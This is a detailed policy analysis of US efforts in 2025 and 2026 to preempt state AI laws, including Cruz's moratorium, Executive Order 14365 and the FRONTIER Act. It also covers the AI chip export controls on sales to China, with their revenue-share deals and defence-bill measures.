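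On 29 June Cruz agreed new terms with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the moratorium. The moratorium would last five years, and states could keep laws on children's safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness, which matters to Nashville's musicians. But those laws could not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, which would have given companies a way to challenge them in court. Blackburn withdrew her support a day later, as Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*, and backed an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

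That margin overstates the opposition. Republicans held 53 seats and could lose only three votes, so a handful of doubters was enough to defeat the moratorium. Once it was clearly going to fail, its supporters had no reason to go on record for it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. The opposition was still unusually broad. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* lists state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans among the opponents, and 17 Republican governors had also written to congressional leaders against it.

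The offer also would have benefited the wrong people. Broadband grants go to a state's broadband office and then to the companies that lay the cable. The people lobbying the senators were the legislators and attorneys general who stood to lose their authority over AI, and they would have got nothing from the grants.

### What a government may attach to a grant

The Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that Congress can't order a state legislature to pass a law or to refrain from passing one. Congress can preempt state law by giving private companies federal duties or rights, and it can pay states to do what it wants. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let Congress withhold 5 per cent of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. Such conditions must be clear, relate to the purpose of the money, and not require the state to do something unconstitutional.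 The money at stake can't be so large that the state has no real choice.

The Court first found a funding condition unconstitutionally coercive in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). States that refused to expand Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, would have lost all their existing Medicaid funds, which made up over a tenth of the average state's budget. Cruz's $500 million was a far smaller share of state budgets. A threat to all BEAD funding would have been a harder case, though BEAD is a one-off grant and much smaller than Medicaid.

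The link between the money and the condition looks weaker. A drinking age is obviously connected to road safety, but a state rule on hiring software has little to do with laying fibre. But courts have rarely struck down a condition for that reason alone, so a state that relied on that argument would be taking a risk.

A president has less power than Congress to set conditions on federal funds. The power to spend belongs to Congress, and an agency can impose only the conditions a statute allows. For this reason, a federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that Trump could not withhold grants on his own authority from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers.

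### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left over once a state has paid for its broadband networks. States had hoped to spend that money, around $20 billion in all, on things such as training and equipment.

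The order threatened states and, unlike Cruz's version, offered no new money. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued within days that a president has no authority to ban state AI regulation. The administration can reply that the 2021 law lets the Commerce Department decide on further uses for leftover money. A state could answer that the law never mentions AI and that the Senate had rejected a similar condition five months earlier, though courts give little weight to what a later Congress declined to pass.

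The order also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when its own statute overrides state AI laws. In July 2026 the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a statement that a law like Colorado's is preempted to the extent it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the FTC has no such power. Such a policy statement doesn't bind courts in any case, though it may worry states.

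Colorado is the main case so far. Its AI Act of 2024 would have required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying the people affected. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's objection that the new law drops many safety and testing requirements.

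The lawsuits may have led Colorado to act sooner, but Polis had doubts about the act when he signed it in 2024, and legislators had already postponed it once while they tried to rewrite it. Other states still enacted AI laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later in the same month that Trump issued his order. In May 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law, SB 5, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, had asked him to veto it.

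It is less clear whether any state has lost money. Broadband Breakfast's reviews of the order's first year describe the Colorado suits and the threat to BEAD funds, but don't mention any grant being withheld over an AI law. The threat can work even if the administration never carries it out. But withholding a state's money would invite a lawsuit, and if the administration lost, other states would have less to fear.

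### The defence bill of late 2025

Trump turned to an executive order after a second attempt in Congress failed. In November 2025 he called for one federal standard for AI and suggested putting it in the annual defence authorization bill. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republican leaders were considering it.

Attaching preemption to a must-pass bill could help only if the provision stayed in the bill until the vote. The people who assemble the defence bill want above all to pass it, so they usually accept an outside measure only if party leaders and the committees that handle the subject don't object. The bill also needs Democratic votes to overcome a Senate filibuster.

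Governors from both parties, dozens of attorneys general and some conservative Republicans opposed the idea. In early December Scalise said the defence bill wasn't the best place for preemption and that leaders would look elsewhere. The final bill did not include it. The bill's managers lost almost nothing by dropping a provision that could have delayed a measure Congress had passed every year for more than six decades.

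### The White House framework of March 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a four-page framework for federal AI legislation. In it, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws and listed what it would support in return. Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again* describes the list, which covers children's safety, electricity costs, intellectual property, free speech and education.

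The framework gave each group somewhat less than it had been asking for. It recommended that Congress require AI services to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm to minors, but without standards that would lead to too many lawsuits. It also recommended writing into law the technology companies' pledge to pay for their data centres' power. Musicians and publishers would be able to bargain collectively with AI developers over licences, but the framework recommended that the law not specify when a developer needs one. The administration's view was that training on copyrighted work is legal.

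It also did not address catastrophic risks from frontier models, and it opposed creating a new federal regulator for AI. Transformer reads this as an effort to split a loose coalition of Republicans and Democrats worried about AI, by offering something on the issues that matter most to Republican voters and nothing on algorithmic discrimination or AI safety. That may be right, but the White House would also have left out safety rules if it simply thought they would slow the industry down.

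House Republican leaders backed the framework at once, but any bill based on it would need Democratic votes in the Senate. Two days earlier, Blackburn had released her own draft, which would impose reporting duties on frontier developers and end the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. She welcomed the framework, but her draft would place much greater demands on the industry.

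### Children's safety in exchange for preemption

By June the White House was negotiating with Blackburn. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) describes a package that would block state AI regulation for three years. In return, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), the NO FAKES Act and a federal age verification requirement. The Senate version of KOSA would impose a "duty of care" on online platforms, requiring them to take reasonable steps against harm to minors from features such as endless scrolling. The NO FAKES Act would let people control digital copies of their own voice and likeness.

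Blackburn was an obvious partner because she had defeated the last moratorium and had worked on these bills for years. Zweifel-Keegan notes that she was also running for governor of Tennessee, and that a new law and Trump's endorsement would both have helped her campaign. Her office promised that the deal would not preempt every law on AI or child safety.

The White House met with conservative advocacy groups, an organization for survivors of sexual violence, and companies that reportedly included Apple, Meta, Google and xAI. At first it wouldn't say which bills it supported. According to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated*, Blackburn later said the White House had signalled support for the duty of care, but officials there still disagreed about how many state laws to preempt.

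House Republicans were the most immediate obstacle. The Senate had passed KOSA by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, and Cruz had promised it would do so again, so Blackburn didn't need to trade anything for Senate support. She needed support in the House, where Speaker Mike Johnson had worried that KOSA could lead to censorship of conservatives. The House Energy and Commerce Committee had its own package, the KIDS Act, which relied more on parental controls and included a version of KOSA without the duty of care. Blackburn said this would let technology companies carry on as before. The White House was therefore offering its influence over the House, and it is hard to know how much that could help her.

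Free-speech groups already opposed the bills themselves, so for them preemption was a further drawback. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union have argued for years that a duty of care would push platforms to remove lawful material about subjects such as sexuality or eating disorders, because deleting a post is safer than defending it in court. Age checks would also require adults to identify themselves before reading or posting material they can now read or post anonymously. The Electronic Frontier Foundation has similar worries about the NO FAKES Act, since a platform afraid of liability might take down parody along with fraud.

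Child-safety groups wanted the bills but were uneasy about accepting preemption to get them. States had passed much of the law protecting children from chatbots and social media, often faster than Congress. If the groups accepted preemption and the House then removed the duty of care, they could end up with a weak federal law and fewer state ones. They also had other options, since Senators Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin were trying to attach separate bills on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material to the next defence authorization, with no preemption in exchange.

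Democrats had even less reason to hurry. Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, said he wanted to act on AI but saw little room in the calendar. Zweifel-Keegan thought he was probably waiting for the elections in November, after which Democrats expected to be in a stronger bargaining position. The Republican leader, John Thune, warned that many senators were worried about infringing on states' rights.

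The package never became law. It included bills meant to win over child-safety groups and recording artists, but free-speech groups had fought those bills for years, so each addition brought in opponents as well as supporters.

### Safety rules in exchange for preemption

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried a trade within AI policy in which developers would accept federal safety duties and states would stop writing their own. This trade is more natural than the one over children's safety, because a federal rule on a subject gives Congress a reason to displace state rules on it.

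Their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, came out on 4 June 2026 with two more sponsors from each party. Its 269 pages covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a plan for catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. They could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft would also require a form of outside audit and protect whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

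In return, for three years, no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on labelling AI-generated content. It said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", although the draft did not distinguish this from preemption.

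The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the draft would turn the existing floor of state law into a federal ceiling. ARI had already begun advertising against preemption in Trahan's home state. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it preempted more than it protected.

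Twelve days later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) quotes their warning that the industry would "weaponize" the clause in court to strike down state laws. Even a narrow clause could have this effect, because a lawsuit can delay a state law for months while a judge decides where a model's development ends and its use begins.

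### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and the duties grow with the developer's size. Every covered developer would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents, such as the theft or loss of control of a model. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending in three years would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion of AI spending would have to keep a licensed outside assessor permanently. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

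The preemption clause also changed. It now bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the clause's targets. States could still pass general laws that don't single out AI developers. They could also regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases. California's law on training data would probably survive, since most of its requirements don't concern catastrophic risk.

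*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would also let state attorneys general receive assessment reports if they opted in, and sue developers that broke the federal rules, as the draft would have. But it puts a state's case on hold if the US attorney general later sues over the same violations. A US attorney general who didn't want a developer punished severely could therefore sue and settle for a small penalty while the state's case was on hold.

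The clause is narrower than the June version but has no expiry date. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah whose frontier safety bill failed this year, has said of the three-year freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI". A permanent ban on state rules in the areas that matter most to frontier safety could be a bigger concession than a temporary ban on a wider range of laws.

The wording also leaves questions for the courts. "New" might mean passed after the federal act, which would spare the three state laws that the summary says the clause targets, or it might mean additional to the federal duties. The clause protects any company that builds or owns an AI model, but the federal duties start at 10^26 operations. A state might therefore be unable to make the developer of a smaller model report a safety incident, even though federal law wouldn't require a report either. Most frontier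 developers also run their own chatbots, which makes it hard to separate a rule on using AI from a rule on developing it.

ARI said in *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* that the sponsors had addressed some of its criticisms, but it still objected to preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. Nine organizations praised the bill through Trahan's office, but CCIA was not one of them. The House referred the bill to two committees.

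On 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers of the next Congress, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill. It would set a minimum standard instead of a maximum, so more protective state laws would stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

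### What each side gets from a ceiling or a floor

Incident reporting is the simplest example of the difference. California's law generally gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's gives it 72 hours. If Congress set a deadline of seven days, it would fall between the two.

| State | Deadline under a federal ceiling | Deadline under a federal floor |
|---|---|---|
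| California | 7 days | 7 days |
| New York | 7 days | 72 hours |
| A state with no law | 7 days | 7 days |
| A state that later chooses 24 hours | 7 days | 24 hours |

A ceiling would give developers one deadline, protect them from stricter ones in future, and leave them only one legislature and one regulator to lobby. Safety advocates would get rules in the states that have none and a tighter deadline in California. But they would lose New York's deadline and the chance to try again in another state if Congress later weakened the federal rule or the administration stopped enforcing it.

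Advocates keep all of that under a floor. Developers gain very little, because a floor removes only the weaker state rules, which a company would already satisfy by following federal law. A developer that operates nationally would have to meet the strictest deadline in any state. A floor therefore removes almost everything that Obernolte and Trahan had been offering the industry in return for its support.

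Some developers might accept a floor anyway, because a good federal standard could persuade states to copy it or pass no law of their own, and it would bind rivals in states without one. The July bill would also make its emergency power the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers might value that limit, if it survives the rewrite, after a year in which the government has improvised much of its AI policy.

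Congress could also take an intermediate position, such as a ceiling that expires or one that applies only if the federal standard is at least as strict as the best state law. Butler would have Congress match the strongest state protections and then rely on ordinary conflict preemption, under which federal law overrides a state law only if a company can't obey both or the state law obstructs the federal one.

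### Who decides that a state law is more protective

A 72-hour limit is clearly stricter than a seven-day one, but other rules are harder to compare. If federal law required developers to undergo a yearly audit and publish the results, while a state required two confidential audits a year, some people would call the state's rule more protective because it catches problems sooner. Others would prefer the federal rule because outsiders can check the results. Which law is more protective may also depend on whether one compares single provisions or whole laws.

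If the statute doesn't say who decides which state laws survive, courts will decide, probably after a developer sues to block a state law. That would be slow, and courts could disagree. American privacy law offers two other models. Under the federal health privacy rules, state laws survive if they are "more stringent", a term the health department has defined in some detail. Under a 1999 law on financial privacy, a federal agency determines whether a state's law gives consumers greater protection, on its own initiative or when someone petitions it.

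An agency could decide whether a state law is more protective faster and more consistently than the courts. But this would also give the president's appointees a say over which state laws survive, and the current administration has called for preempting state AI laws generally. Appointees who share that view could rule that hardly any state law is more protective, and the federal floor would then work much like a ceiling. Trahan has not released the full text of her revised bill, and its clause on who decides may matter as much as its use of the word "floor".

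### Conflicting rules and what they cost

Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, made the industry's case for federal preemption at a panel in Washington on 1 December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith 2026) reports that he cited online safety laws that require a company to check users' ages while limiting the personal information it can collect to do so. Schruers also worried that states would define AI products differently, and that smaller companies might pull out of states where compliance costs too much.

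These problems are real, but they are weaker arguments for preempting frontier safety laws. Two rules conflict in the strict sense only if a company can't obey both, and a developer that reports incidents within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline. Trahan's own summary describes the three state frontier laws as closely related, and those laws apply mainly to very large companies that can afford lawyers. Schruers's example concerns age checks, which the FRONTIER Act would mostly leave to the states. His point about definitions is stronger, because a developer could put a lot of effort into showing fifty states the same thing in fifty formats.

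CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

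So more than nine-tenths of the saving depends on how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises output. Federal taxes take roughly 17 per cent of national income, so $561 billion in revenue implies a little over $3 trillion of additional income. That is close to 1 per cent of likely US output over the decade, which is a lot to attribute to state AI laws. The estimate also covers preemption of state AI laws generally, whereas the FRONTIER Act would preempt rules in three narrow areas. Even if the $600 billion were right, it would be little use for estimating that bill's savings.

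Wagener's analysis counts 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, of which 131 passed. These totals indicate how much work it takes to follow state legislatures, but not how often their laws conflict. If ten states pass the same rule, the count rises by ten, but the laws hardly conflict.

Supporters of state laws first point out that Congress hasn't acted. Fiefia said on the same panel that states can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on, and the FRONTIER Act borrows heavily from laws that California and New York passed first. A state can also correct a mistake in its next session, while a federal law might go unchanged for decades. But California's rules affect models that people use everywhere, so voters in Utah or Texas live partly under a law they had no say in.

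Fiefia would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and have the federal government deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The FRONTIER Act divides the work in a fairly similar way, although Fiefia opposes broad preemption. This suggests that part of the disagreement comes from distrust. A state legislator may be willing to leave catastrophic risk to Congress once a strong federal law exists, but not on the promise of one.

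### The position in early December 2026

Lawmakers still had not agreed on whether federal AI rules should preempt state ones, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (4 December 2026). The executive order remained in force, and no court had ruled on the federal challenge to a state AI law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act will expire with this Congress in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

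The next Congress will probably start from federal standards that set a minimum for state AI laws. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who will join the House leadership in January, has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling, and he is drafting one that treats them as a floor. He doesn't object to preemption in principle. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) quotes him asking the industry whether it would rather have the federal government or fifty states make the rules.

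Republicans and the industry can block a floor, because Democrats will have only 56 of the 60 senators needed to end a filibuster, and Trump, whose framework opposes stricter state rules, can veto any bill. Democrats can in turn block a ceiling. If nothing passes, the state laws stay in force, which suits Democrats better than it suits Republicans and the industry. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and each additional state law gives developers more reason to settle for something less than a ceiling. None of the three speakers on the December panel expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

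## Chip export controls in trade talks and defence bills

In December 2025, Congress left both preemption and a limit on selling American AI chips to China out of the defence bill. A year later, congressional leaders agreed to put three measures on chips and chipmaking machines into the next one. Between the two bills, the Trump administration allowed some sales to China in return for a share of the money.

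### A rule with individual exceptions

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to export listed products. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the list and decides on applications. Since October 2022 it has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The requirement is a general rule that applies to every company selling these chips. But officials grant licences one application at a time, for a particular buyer and quantity, and they can approve one company and refuse another. A licence is therefore a separable benefit, like a tax agreement with a data-centre operator in Virginia, though it is valuable only because the sale would otherwise be illegal.

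Officials can also grant exceptions more readily without changing the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) did this in January for chips such as Nvidia's H200. Officials had previously refused licences by default, but now they consider each application on its merits. The policy covers chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000, according to the legal news service JD Supra. This figure is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 15,832. AMD's MI325X comes to about 20,900, just under the limit, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well over it.

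The seller must show, among other things, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips' performance and security. The terms do not require anyone to test the models that the buyer trains on the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that sales on these terms would strengthen the American technology industry.

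The public usually can't see who receives these licences, because export law keeps applications confidential. In November 2026 the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released some of the records. Lau and colleagues report that, according to these records, officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. If Tencent's chips were all H200s, each running at a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations a second, together they could perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in about 19 days. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

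### The government's share of sales

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for permission to make those sales, according to Tax Notes. The companies had designed these weaker chips for the Chinese market. The agreement was informal at first, and an official told Export Compliance Daily that the licences did not include the payment as a condition (*US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*, 2025). The White House was still working out how to collect the money and whether it legally could, according to *White House confirms it's still figuring out the legality* (Tom's Hardware).

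In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent. This time officials arranged to collect the money indirectly, by combining the new licence policy with a 25 per cent tariff on imports of certain chips, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* explains. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but they pass through American customs on the way to China because a laboratory in the United States has to test them. Nvidia can't easily avoid the detour, because officials still presume they will refuse licences for shipments to China from other countries, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

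The August arrangement would raise $15 million on $100 million of chips, and the January one would raise $25 million if the customs value equals the sale price. Both have probably raised far less than the announcements implied, because Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the weaker chips and the H200 trade had hardly begun when Nvidia stopped it.

Critics make two legal objections, both set out in a letter from members of Congress (Office of Representative Linda Sánchez, 2025). The 2018 act forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on goods "exported from any State". The Constitution allows genuine user fees, such as a charge for docking at a government port, but Jensen, a law professor quoted by Fortune (2025), could not see what service the chip companies were paying for.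 In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a supposed user fee on exports that was meant to fund harbour upkeep but was based on the value of the cargo rather than the exporter's use of the harbour (Washington Examiner, *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?*).

The tariff changes both arguments. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought the constitutional objection to the August deal was weaker for chips that went to China from another country, since no American state had exported them. Under the January arrangement the chips do leave from an American state, but the government can say that it taxed them on the way in. The tariff exempts chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses, which makes it look more like a charge on exports. Its legal basis, Section 232 of the 1962 trade act that Lowi wrote about, lets the president restrict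 imports that threaten national security, which makes it an odd basis for taxing chips that the importer wants to re-export immediately.

These objections matter only if somebody can bring a case. Nvidia and AMD have little reason to, because keeping 75 or 85 per cent of the revenue is better than making no sale. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, lists others who might be able to sue, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies and American customers who wait longer for chips.

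The payments also change what officials and companies bargain over. Taking 25 per cent of the price doesn't make a dangerous sale safe, and there is no security reason to charge for a harmless one. A charge could in theory compensate the public for a small risk, but it should then rise with the power of the chip or the danger posed by the buyer, and a flat percentage does neither. The charge gives the government a financial reason to approve sales and companies a reason to ask what permission would cost. The limits still apply to everyone, so the system remains partly regulatory, but the licences have become more like the share deals that Commerce negotiated with chip manufacturers.

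### Chips and rare earths

Governments can bargain over export licences too. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and some chipmaking equipment. In April 2025, during a tariff fight with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven of them. That month the United States also restricted exports of the H20, an Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. When the administration relented on the H20 in July, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described this as part of a trade deal over magnets.

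A larger exchange followed in the autumn. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by those companies. On 9 October China announced much wider rare-earth controls, which would cover even foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. After he met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, the United States suspended its ownership rule and China suspended its October controls, both for a year. The United States also halved a 20 per cent tariff it had imposed over fentanyl, and China promised to buy American soybeans.

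This was a real exchange, because each government stopped doing something that hurt the other. But the two export controls they traded were only weeks old, so giving them up mostly restored the early September position. China's licensing rules from April stayed in place. Such a bargain can leave both sides better off than they would be in a trade war, but no better off than before the threats began. It may also encourage governments to create new restrictions to give up next time.

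Trump said that he and Xi had not discussed Blackwell chips. His December decision on the H200 was a separate American announcement, and China made no public concession in return. The Congressional Research Service reports that former officials worry about both the revenue shares and the trade talks. Earlier American governments had refused to negotiate over security controls in exchange for trade concessions, and Beijing now has a reason to keep asking for looser controls.

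The autumn exchange did not include model safety. Neither government agreed to test its most capable models or limit what developers could train.

### The AI dialogue of 2026

AI safety did appear in the announcements after Trump and Xi met again in September 2026. The United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China's statement called it the China–US AI dialogue.

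An incident channel could be useful if, for example, an AI system from one country broke into computers in the other and officials there thought it was a deliberate state attack. But agreeing to talk commits a government to much less than agreeing to inspections. The two governments had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither step depended on chip licences. The 2026 summit also covered tariffs, so the AI dialogue may have helped the wider deal, but that doesn't show that either government gave a tariff cut or an export licence in exchange for the dialogue.

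The United States added controls despite the dialogue. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at Chinese developers who rent computing power in other countries, a common way around the chip limits. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that companies now need a licence to ship certain chips to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to firms headquartered in China.

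### The GAIN AI Act

The chip measure that failed in 2025 would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the defence bill that September (Congressional Record, 2025). A company wanting to sell advanced chips to China, or to certain other countries of concern, would first have to publish the price and quantity. American buyers would then have 15 business days to claim the chips on the same terms. The company would also have to certify that it had no backlog of American orders and was not offering foreigners a better deal. Officials would have to refuse any application without this certificate.

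The act's sponsors argued that chips for China used up factory capacity that could have served Americans. If they were right, each licence would make another buyer wait longer, so officials could not grant licences as separate favours. This gave some large companies a reason to support the restriction. Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* reports that Microsoft and Amazon were in favour, along with AI safety advocates and politicians who wanted a harder line on China.

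Nvidia replied that it would not deprive American customers of chips. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argues that the act would depress the price of American chips, because a foreign buyer would know that somebody else could take over any deal it negotiated. It also argues that the term "backlog" was too vague, since production delays are often outside a chip company's control. It quotes Amazon and Microsoft executives who had recently said that electricity was holding them back more than chips were. That is somewhat at odds with their companies' support for the act, although a company may reasonably want priority in case chips become scarce later.

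The Senate passed its defence bill with the GAIN AI Act included on 9 October, according to CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*. The House version had nothing similar, so the measure would survive only if negotiators from both chambers agreed to keep it. The White House opposed it, fearing that it would hinder sales of American chips worldwide. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had asked Senate Republicans in September to drop it, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). In November officials urged Congress to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025), and in December the negotiators left it out.

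Part of the idea survived in the H200 rule of January 2026, which also requires sellers to show that American customers won't go short. Senator Jim Banks' office claims in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the rule adopted the act's core principles. But an administration can change a rule more easily than a statute, which is one reason Banks tried again.

### The three bills of 2026

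The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues described a November draft as a permanent ban, but Maggie Eastland, reporting on the negotiations on 4 December, gave the 18-month minimum. For less advanced chips, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that exports would not reduce American supply or help unauthorized users gain remote access. The act is also meant to stop Chinese companies from remotely using advanced chips located in other countries.

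The version first introduced in the House would also have given Congress 30 days to block certain licences by joint resolution. FDD Action (2026), a group that campaigns for a tougher policy on China, wanted Congress to review chip exports as it reviews foreign arms sales. The president's power to veto such a resolution limits this check. In 2019 Trump vetoed resolutions to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him.

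The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines, would have American officials negotiate with allies over limits on sales to China, and then impose controls on foreign companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML. An earlier draft would have stopped ASML from servicing some machines already in China. The latest draft would let it do so with an American licence.

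The industry's objections are partly practical and partly about competition. A trade association called the tracking requirement potentially infeasible. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the bills to a measure he voted for in the 1998 defence bill, which put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears the same will happen with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from about 300,000 a year earlier.

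The satellite case is a fair warning, especially about how long a bad rule can last. Congress did not vote to loosen the rule until December 2012, in another defence bill. Huawei's growth is harder to interpret, because American limits gave Chinese customers a reason to buy from Huawei while the Chinese government was also steering them away from Nvidia. The number of chips also doesn't show their computing power. In any case, Beijing denounced the bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

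### What changed between the two defence bills

By July 2026 the managers of the Senate defence bill had included all three measures in their package of amendments. They had also cut the proposed ban from two years to 18 months, according to a press report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. The House's defence bill again lacked comparable provisions. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to the measures. He was the last of the lawmakers whose approval they needed. As of 4 December, Congress had neither released nor passed the final bill.

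| | GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Three chip bills, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect | American buyers get first refusal on chips bound for China | A temporary ban on the best chips, location tracking, and limits on chipmaking machines |
| House support | A companion bill, but nothing in the defence bill | Foreign Affairs Committee approval of all three, but nothing in the defence bill |
| White House | Opposed, and lobbied against it | Opposed as of August |
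| Result | Left out | Cleared for inclusion, not yet law |

The House committee had approved AI OVERWATCH by 42 votes to 2 in January. In August conservative groups including Heritage Action asked House leaders to keep the three bills, in a letter that the Foundation for American Innovation published as *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*. Semafor reported at the time that the White House opposed the bills. But the White House was in a weaker position to object than in 2025, because Trump had repeatedly said China should not get Blackwell chips, so Banks could present the ban as Trump's own policy. Nvidia also had less revenue at stake, since it had stopped selling H200s to China and told investors to expect nothing from that market.

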